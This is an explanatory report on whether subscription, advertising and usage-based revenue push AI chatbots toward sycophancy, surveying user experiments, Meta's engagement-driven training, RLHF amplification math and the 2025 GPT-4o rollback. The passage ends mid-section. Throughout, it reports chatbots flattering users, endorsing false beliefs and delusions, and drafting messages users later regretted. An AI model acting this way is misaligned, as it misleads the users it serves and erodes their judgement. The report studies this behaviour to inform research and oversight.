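# How subscription, advertising and usage-based revenue affect sycophancy in AI chatbots

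## What is sycophancy, and how do chatbot companies earn money?

Sycophancy in an AI chatbot is the tendency to agree with, validate or praise a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from large amounts of text. The companies then adjust these models with a reward signal, a score that determines which responses the model learns to produce more often. Some companies charge a monthly fee, some sell advertising, some bill by the amount of text, and the largest do several of these. If people prefer a flattering chatbot and use it more or keep it longer, flattery may be worth money to the company, and the amount may depend on its sources of revenue.

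Little evidence compares the revenue models directly. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former US consumer-protection officials, lists questions for AI companies, including whether they have run A/B tests on sycophancy and what the tests showed about retention (the share of customers who stay) and conversion (a free user's move to a paid plan). A/B tests give random groups of users different versions of a product. Few answers are public, so arguments about revenue models rely more on economic theory and analogies with older media than on measurements of chatbots.

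### What counts as sycophancy

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with an error. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, the chatbot answers Canberra, the user insists it is Sydney, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. A chatbot can also validate a bad decision. If a user plans to borrow against their house to buy a friend's failing restaurant, the chatbot might praise their courage and offer to draft the loan application. A third form is empty praise, such as telling someone that a flat first draft of a poem is ready for a publisher.

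Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, classify sycophancy by what the chatbot goes along with. Informational sycophancy concerns a factual claim, as with Sydney, and cognitive sycophancy concerns a judgement, as with the restaurant. Affective sycophancy concerns the user's feelings. For example, a chatbot might hear one side of a family quarrel and tell the user that their fury is entirely justified. The paper also distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, which means producing claims with no basis in reality or the available data. A sycophantic reply can be entirely accurate, as when it quotes the poem's two good lines and ignores the other thirty.

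Human flatterers usually want something from the person they flatter. Du and colleagues argue that a model doesn't, and that its sycophancy comes from training data, training objectives and design choices. Any motive must therefore belong to the company that makes those choices, which is why its sources of income matter.

Warmth is separate from sycophancy because it concerns tone. A chatbot can warmly acknowledge how much a user's restaurant means to them and then show that the loan payments exceed its takings. It can also be sycophantic without warmth, for example by answering a false claim with a curt "correct."

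Dependence means use that a person finds hard to reduce, or that replaces their own judgement or other people, beyond what they would choose on reflection. Du and colleagues treat it as a possible effect of sycophancy, since constant validation may encourage people to over-rely on the system, and Georgetown Law lists emotional dependence among the reported harms. But a chatbot that never flatters can also cause dependence. For example, a student who gets honest and excellent edits may stop drafting without them. A company could therefore remove flattery from its product and still profit from users' dependence.

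The last related behaviour is sponsor steering, or shaping an answer to favour a paying advertiser. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, give the example of a sponsored comparison that favours a product less suited to the user's needs. A sycophantic comparison would favour whichever product the user already seemed to want. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI keeps to this completely, it rules out sponsor steering but does not change how sycophantic the answers are.

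### Who pays, and for what

A flat subscription is a monthly fee that stays the same however much the user chats. The user pays it, or an employer pays it per seat. ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro each cost $20 a month, according to *OpenAI* and *Anthropic*, company profiles by the market research firm Sacra. OpenAI also sells a plan called Go at $8 in the US and Pro plans at up to $500. Few of these plans are completely flat, however. They come with usage allowances, which are larger on more expensive plans, and both companies sell at least some customers extra use beyond the limit, so a heavy user's bill can still rise with usage.

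With advertising, the user pays less or nothing, and a third party pays for the chance to reach that user. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults on the free tier and on Go. During the test, it chose each ad by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Advertisers can pay for views, for clicks, or for campaigns aimed at outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts most ChatGPT campaigns in the last two groups. A long conversation in which the user doesn't click an ad may therefore earn very little.

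Under usage-based pricing, customers pay more the more they use a model. Usage is usually measured in tokens, the units in which models read and write, each roughly a short word or part of one. Most of the customers are software developers and other businesses that connect their programs to a model through an interface called an API. They pay separately for the text they send and the text they get back. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, one of its cheaper models, costs $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million out. A company can also charge per message or per completed task, and Anthropic adds 8 cents for every active hour of its hosted agents, systems that carry out long jobs through many model calls in a row. With usage-based pricing, the person chatting is often not the one paying. A tutoring app might charge parents a flat fee and pay a model company by the token, so the same conversation falls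 under two revenue models, one for the app's maker and one for the model's maker.

In-app purchases are one-off payments that users make inside a product, as in mobile games. Users can buy extra messages, a voice, generated pictures or a virtual gift. These purchases particularly suit companion apps, which are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant.

Free tiers bring in no fees. The company pays the inference cost, meaning the cost of the computing needed to produce each response, and hopes to recover it through ads or by converting free users into paying subscribers. OpenAI lets free users turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day, so it already trades messages, ads and fees against one another. Ji and colleagues use a theoretical model of a company with no competitors to study how such trade-offs affect a whole menu of plans. If improving a cheap plan would tempt premium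 subscribers to downgrade, the company has a reason to limit that plan's quality. In their model, the partly ad-supported plans in the middle end up worse than they would be under subscriptions alone, which lets the company charge more for an unchanged ad-free plan. The result is purely theoretical, but it is a reason not to judge any tier in isolation, since what a company gains from a free user depends partly on what it sells to other users.

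### Where the money came from in 2026

Most of Anthropic's revenue is usage-based. In the first nine months of 2026, the company earned $26.3 billion from usage (79% of revenue) and $6.9 billion from subscriptions (21%), according to Sacra. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the company's filing for a stock market listing, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion.

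Much of the metered work behind the 79% is coding and other delegated tasks rather than people chatting with Claude. In these tasks, a model may read files and run tests for hours with no user present to flatter. Most revenue comes from large customers. About 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months supplied 74% of revenue in that period, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

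OpenAI has a broader mix and names four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, usage-based APIs and advertising. Sacra estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $40 billion in July 2026, with more than half from enterprise customers. Enterprise revenue combines per-seat fees with metered use, so it does not divide neatly into flat and usage-based income. OpenAI had more than 50 million subscribers in February 2026, and in August it counted more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Roughly one user in twenty therefore pays, and the rest are potential subscribers or an audience for advertisers.

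Advertising is still a small part of this revenue. OpenAI announced at the end of August 2026 that ChatGPT ads had reached an annualized rate of $1 billion, about a fortieth of the total. The company told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). The 2026 target already looks hard to reach. Even if the ads had earned at the August rate from their first day, they would have brought in a little over half a billion dollars by the end of that month, leaving nearly $2 billion to earn in the last four months of the year. Still, a company can begin to shape a product around income it expects, so projected ad revenue can affect its incentives as well as actual ad revenue.

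An annualized figure, or run rate, scales up a recent period to a year. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report in which an unnamed source says Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of consumption sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. The quarterly and nine-month figures above are revenue that Anthropic recorded. For sales through cloud partners, Anthropic books the full amount the customer pays, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain sales. The revenue shares within each company are therefore more informative than a comparison of the two companies' totals.

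Google's and Meta's chatbot revenue is harder to quantify, because both companies run their chatbots as part of much larger businesses funded mainly by advertising. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, and the company also sells Gemini by subscription and by the token. It places ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and Ji and colleagues note that it uses both the user's query and the generated answer to serve them. Meta uses what people do with its AI features to personalise ads across its apps, so it can later earn money from a conversation with its assistant even if no ad appears in the chat.

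A typical companion app depends far more on revenue from the people who chat with it, since few of these apps have a large enterprise business. It offers some free chat, sells a monthly subscription for more chat or extra features, and often adds in-app purchases. Most of these apps belong to private companies, and reliable figures on how their revenue is divided are scarce.

### One more message, one more month

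To compare the incentives, suppose a user sends 600 messages a month, about 20 a day, and each costs the company 1 cent to answer. The user costs $6 a month to serve. Suppose also that 10% of customers leave each month, a rate known as monthly churn. If that rate stays constant, the average user stays for 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 months.

The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any company's actual customers, but one cent is a plausible order of magnitude. At OpenAI's October 2026 list prices, a message that sends 2,000 tokens of conversation to the mid-priced GPT-6.1 Sol and gets 600 tokens back would cost a developer 1 cent. The same message would cost a twentieth of a cent on the small GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's own costs may be lower than these prices.

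One extra message changes profit by the revenue it brings in minus the cent it costs. For now, it only matters whether that change is positive or negative.

| How the company earns | Revenue from one extra message | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | None | Negative |
| Free tier without ads | None at the time | Negative, unless it helps to bring about a conversion |
| Advertising | Average ad income per message | Positive if above 1 cent |
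| Usage-based pricing | The price of the message | Positive if above 1 cent |
| In-app purchases | Average purchases per message | Positive if above 1 cent |

When a plan includes a monthly allowance and charges for extra use, each message only adds to the company's costs until the user reaches the limit. After that, the company earns revenue from each message.

Flattery could raise profit in two ways. First, it could lead people to use the chatbot more each month, which companies track as engagement (messages sent, minutes spent or days active). The table shows whether that extra use raises or lowers profit under each revenue model. Second, flattery could keep users from leaving as soon, which lowers churn. An extra month is profitable under any of these models if the user brings in more than the $6 it costs to serve them. Conversion belongs in this second category because it adds paying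 months.

Under advertising or metered pricing with a healthy margin, flattery raises profit both when it makes users chat more and when it keeps them as customers for longer. Under a flat fee, extra chatting raises the company's costs but not its revenue, so flattery that makes a subscriber chat more is profitable only if it also keeps that person subscribed for long enough to cover the added cost.

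## Do users reward flattery, and are companies supplying more of it?

These incentives exist only if users respond to flattery. Few A/B tests are public, so outside researchers rely on weaker evidence of demand, such as ratings of quality and trust, stated willingness to return, and which chatbot people choose for another conversation.

### Personal conflicts and politics

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four. Participants then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum's users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from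 their past with a chatbot for eight rounds.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. After the live chat, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot reported 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more trust in its morals. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. That 13% is a difference in average ratings, about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, so it doesn't mean that 13% more customers would stay with a flattering product.

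The same chatbot made people worse at handling their conflicts. They rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to remove a harmful behaviour that users like.

However, the comparison is more extreme than the choice a company faces. According to the preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the two live chatbots both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. People who prefer approval to condemnation might still be happy with a balanced chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

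In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, in random order. One affirmed the user's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. When asked which they most wanted to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than other participants to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Each trial conversation lasted only three turns, so the result measures a first impression.

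People also prefer sycophantic responses in political conversations. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to the summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), participants rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots also made participants' attitudes more extreme and certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed the chats because the chatbots validated them.

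Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, though it is harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed stories of persecution or told users that someone in their life was "toxic" or "narcissistic". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Even the most common severe type, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

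Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations on which users had left feedback. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Yet some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and felt that the words weren't their own, so a thumbs-up can reflect satisfaction that doesn't last. The comparison covers only people who chose to leave feedback, and disempowerment is broader than sycophancy, since a chatbot can write someone's love letters without praising that person. A thumbs-up also doesn't measure whether users keep using the chatbot or pay for it.

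Conversation length is closer to what a company might earn from. In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or ascribed grand significance to them. This correlation could run in either direction, and a person absorbed in a delusion may both write more and draw more endorsement from the chatbot.

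### An experiment on economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no demand for extra flattery. They recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The tasks, many with real money at stake, included dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

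Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a baseline chatbot, or a more sycophantic one, after which participants made their final choice. The baseline instructions imitated the style of consumer products such as ChatGPT. The sycophantic version added one sentence telling the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Half the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2.

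The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra sentence increased this to 77% and made the chatbot more agreeable and flattering in every task.

After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was on a five-point scale. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in a future conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so the answers had some consequence.

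| Outcome | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

The penalties for extra sycophancy are tiny, and the one for repeat choice is only weakly significant. Its margin of error runs from a drop of about 3 percentage points to no difference, which leaves almost no room for a gain. Participants also cared roughly three times as much about which model they got. For tasks like these, a company that wants people to come back would do better to improve its model than to make it more flattering.

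Chatting with the baseline AI also improved decisions. Without a chat, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely the choices in a task spread). The baseline chatbot narrowed this gap by about a fifth. It lowered the choices of people leaning towards a higher number by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning lower by 0.103. It moved people away from their initial leanings even though it mostly gave them arguments for those leanings. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

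Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the information in the replies. Someone who leans towards investing heavily has probably already thought of the reasons to do so, and a single neglected reason against it may carry more weight than several familiar ones in favour. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap between the two groups by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Sycophancy removed most of the baseline chatbot's influence but didn't push people towards extremes.

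This may be why participants found it slightly less useful. If people come to a chatbot for information, flattery can displace some of that information. Participants were also more eager to consult the AI on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones.

### Sycophancy across companies and over time

To see whether their chatbots were typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI. The messages covered each of the 30 tasks twice, with the user leaning a different way each time. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and every model agreed with and flattered the user on average. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the enhanced version.

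The first few models in the comparison were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, the trend has been slightly upward but not statistically significant. If it were real and continued, it would take about ten years for models to reach the enhanced chatbot's level of sycophancy.

Other tests find the same behaviour across companies. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for advice and other descriptions of people's conduct. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

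Seven of those 11 models, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The maker normally earns nothing when someone else runs such a model, and doesn't see the conversations. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also rely on very different sources of revenue, yet all their models are sycophantic, so no single source of revenue can be necessary for sycophancy. A cause that the companies share, such as training on human judgements of which reply is better, is a simpler explanation.

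Revenue could still affect how much sycophancy a company allows. Makers of open-weight models want people to adopt their models, and some sell hosted access to them, so they also benefit from pleasing users. A company may also use one model for subscribers, free users who see ads, and businesses that pay by the token, so a behavior that one group rewards can reach the others. Eight companies that differ in size, training methods and customers are too few to separate these influences. A better test would compare one company's chatbot before and after a change in how it earns money, or compare the versions it gives to paying and ad-supported users.

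The flat trend doesn't show that companies lack an incentive to flatter users either. The incentive could already have led them to roughly the amount of flattery that users like, in which case sycophancy would stay level. Conlon and Schwardmann consider it possible that companies calibrate their models this way.

Their comparison also covers only first replies to questions about economic and social decisions. Long personal conversations may have changed differently. In the Claude feedback data that Sharma and colleagues examined, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They couldn't identify the cause, which may have been a change in the models, in the kinds of people who leave feedback, or in how much users trust AI. The available evidence therefore can't establish whether companies are supplying more sycophancy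 in personal conversations.

### Why the experiments reach different results

The experiments varied both the subject of the conversation and the alternative to the flattering chatbot.

| Experiment | Subject | Alternative to the flattering chatbot | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | One that condemned the user's actions | The flattering one |
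| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | One that challenged the user's views | The flattering one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | A neutral one and a challenging one | The flattering one, for 54.6% of people |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic and social decisions | An ordinary, mildly sycophantic one | The ordinary one, by a small margin |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the sycophantic chatbot was compared with. Almost any company would expect complaints if its chatbot condemned customers over a painful quarrel. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that most participants still preferred the sycophantic chatbot when a neutral one was available. This suggests that, at least in personal conversations, the preference is not only a dislike of criticism.

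The subject probably matters too. Praise won't help someone earn a bonus for estimating a tax bill, but someone asking whether they wronged their sister has their self-image at stake. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may have stronger effects in matters closer to a person's identity or ego. Their moral tasks showed the same narrowing of choices as the others, but those tasks involved decisions such as sharing money with a stranger or pricing a carbon offset, and didn't ask people to judge their own past behaviour towards someone they knew.

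Sycophancy also seems to be most common where people may want it most. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations, in which sycophancy occurred most often in relationship advice. A company that studied only coding or tax questions could conclude that its users dislike flattery because it would miss the conversations in which they reward it.

Another explanation, suggested by Conlon and Schwardmann, is that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation users like best, their "bliss point". On this view, people prefer some flattery to none but find a large amount tiresome or unhelpful. This would reconcile the results, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one from which they had removed validating language, while Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that already had plenty. OpenAI's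 withdrawal of an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 also suggests that a company can add more flattery than users like.

But the experiment tested only two levels of flattery, so it can't show which level users like most. Participants liked a chatbot slightly less when 77% of its arguments were supportive than when 62% were. If liking rises with flattery up to some point and then falls, the peak must be below 77%, but it could be at 55%, 62% or 70%. If it were at 70%, users would still reward an ordinary chatbot for becoming noticeably more flattering, though not for the large increase the experiment tested.

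The peak may also differ between people and between topics. An average effect near zero could combine users who find praise irritating with others who would like more. If a chatbot can adapt its style to each person, a company could flatter only those who respond well. An experiment that varied flattery in several small steps, in personal conversations as well as economic ones, would show how much scope companies have to do this.

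### Users who notice the flattery

Competition would discourage sycophancy more strongly if users noticed it and disliked it. People can recognise it when researchers ask them to look. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated how sycophantic chatbots seemed, and their average ratings of the high- and low-sycophancy versions differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. The two versions differed far more in uncritical agreement and obsequiousness than in excitement, so an enthusiastic tone alone may be a poor guide to whether a chatbot is sycophantic.

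People who aren't looking for flattery often mistake it for good judgement. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often when the chatbot had sided with them as when it had sided against them.

Reddit users who notice sycophancy are divided about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately bad business ideas. Others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and found those models more critical. One user noticed that ChatGPT said they were correct whenever they pushed back, even though they knew they were sometimes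 wrong.

ChatGPT users on Reddit described responses to sycophancy that would affect a company's revenue in different ways. Some wrote custom instructions asking for criticism, and others learned to skip the compliments, so the company kept both groups as users. Some switched to a competitor or stopped using AI for emotional matters. Others wanted the validation, particularly people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. These are rough estimates from word lists, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit aren't typical users. Still, the discussion shows that users who notice flattery don't always reject it.

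Knowing about sycophancy may not protect people from its effects either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who is unsure whether a claim is true. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, and the user updates their belief. An impartial chatbot picks its evidence at random from what it has found, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated.

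Simulated users almost never became 99% confident in the false answer when the chatbot was impartial, but about half of those who didn't know about its bias became that confident when it was always sycophantic. Knowing that the chatbot might be sycophantic made this less common but didn't eliminate it, even when the chatbot could cite only true facts. A user who knows that the chatbot is selecting evidence still can't see what it left out. This theoretical result doesn't estimate how often real users become deluded. Chandra and colleagues also cite experiments in which some people who detected sycophancy became more sceptical, while others considered it acceptable or even desirable.

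Batista and Griffiths found a related problem when they asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another sequence. Of those using GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

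The chatbots' different roles seem to explain why Conlon and Schwardmann observed better decisions. In the number game, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, so examples that fitted a wrong guess taught the player nothing. In the economic tasks, the chatbot could raise considerations that people had overlooked. Even there, the more sycophantic version raised people's certainty more than the baseline did, but apparently reduced their errors less. Users who leave a conversation mistaken and more confident have little reason to cancel a subscription or try a competitor.

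### Repeated use and the people around the user

A single conversation can't show whether people tire of flattery or come to rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

Participants showed little sign of tiring of the sycophantic chatbot. They felt more understood by it than by the neutral one at the start, and the difference grew, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. By the end, participants with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to turn to the chatbot and to friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than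 among participants with the neutral chatbot.

They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this drop in satisfaction was associated with how closely the chatbot matched friends and family in making people feel understood. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. They also felt less need to discuss the problem further.

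These effects are small and don't amount to dependence, since the participants hadn't lost control of their use or withdrawn from other people. But they suggest how flattery could make a chatbot harder to give up, by making the alternatives seem less rewarding. That could be worth more to a company than a pleasant first impression. The experiment couldn't test whether flattery leads people to chat more or subscribe for longer, because the researchers set the number of sessions and paid participants to complete them.

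## How does pressure for revenue reach a model's training?

A company can't train a chatbot directly on revenue, so it picks a user behaviour that it expects to bring in money, such as returning each day, and uses A/B tests to see which candidate model encourages it most. Managers then decide which model to release. The company may also include users' reactions in the reward signal. Any of these steps can introduce flattery, including some where revenue plays no part.

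### How Meta trained chatbots for engagement

Meta has published an unusually complete account of this process. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how the company developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was to increase engagement, which they measured by how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and, among those who used them, how much they did (depth).

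Engagement can be measured only after people have used a model, and no formula connects it to the model's internal settings. Meta therefore trained other models to predict what would engage users. The main one learned from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging, and its predictions served as the reward signal. Others learned from users' behaviour. One predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and another predicted whether they would give a thumbs-up. Both helped to select examples for training the next version.

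Meta then ran seven-day A/B tests, in which seven of the eight versions it deployed between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Over the whole project, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Neither change amounts to sycophancy. But the characters could have become more sycophantic without anyone noticing, because none of the main response metrics that Nie and colleagues list, such as length, emojis and needless refusals, measures unwarranted agreement.

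Meta also trained versions of its general assistant, Meta AI, on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers chose this "Love" reaction partly because it predicted retention. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a new user marked with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the person was still active in the second week.

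Researchers trained three versions of a model, giving users' Love reactions no weight, a small weight or a larger weight, and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. In a live A/B test, the larger weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 28%, from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies. The model's tone became more positive and "bubbly", and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The smaller weight raised Love reactions by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

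The training also had an effect that Meta didn't want. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model began saying goodbye too early and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Even a signal chosen for its link to retention can therefore teach a model behavior that doesn't serve the company's commercial goals.

How a company makes money matters most when it chooses a training target and when it decides which model to release. A company that sells ads has reason to want more sessions, while one that sells subscriptions should care about renewals. But most monthly subscribers in a seven-day test won't come up for renewal before the test ends. Even a company that sells subscriptions may therefore choose its models by daily use, because daily use is quick to measure.

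Choosing which model to release can also increase flattery, even when nothing in training rewards it. Suppose a company's candidate models differ slightly in how flattering they are, and people return a little more often to the more flattering ones. If the company always releases the candidate that people return to most, its chatbot will become more flattering over successive versions.

### Flattery without a revenue motive

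Much of the pressure towards agreement comes from an ordinary training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, who had no stake in whether users renewed a subscription. It estimated how well each of 23 features predicted which reply the crowdworkers preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, although the crowdworkers also tended to favour truthful replies.

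Even a small preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, to a first approximation, training makes replies that endorse the user's belief more common if they score higher on average than replies that don't, and less common if they score lower.

Training can amplify a model's tendency to endorse false beliefs. Developers usually penalise a model during training for moving too far from its starting point. If every endorsing reply scores g points more than every other reply, and the penalty has strength β, full training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(g/β). Suppose the model endorses a false belief in 20% of its replies, g is 0.1 and β is 0.05. Training raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85, so the model endorses the belief in about 65% of its replies. Shapira and colleagues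 also derive the smallest correction that prevents such an increase, a penalty on agreement. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

Newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than often assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded replies in three sets of human comparisons, including the Anthropic data. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

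| Dataset | Who compared the replies | All claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had made the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing chatbots | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

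Much of the overall preference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The large figure for Chatbot Arena is worrying because its voters were choosing between replies to their own messages, much as users of a commercial chatbot judge replies when they press thumbs-up. The datasets also differ in topics and in the models compared, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of asking users. Still, a company that replaces trained raters with its own customers may train its model to flatter more, and it has a financial reason to replace them because customers' ratings are free.

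Sycophancy can also increase after training ends. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Companies add memory and personalisation to make a chatbot more useful and harder to leave, so their efforts to retain users can increase sycophancy even if the model stays the same.

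### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company published two accounts of the episode. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

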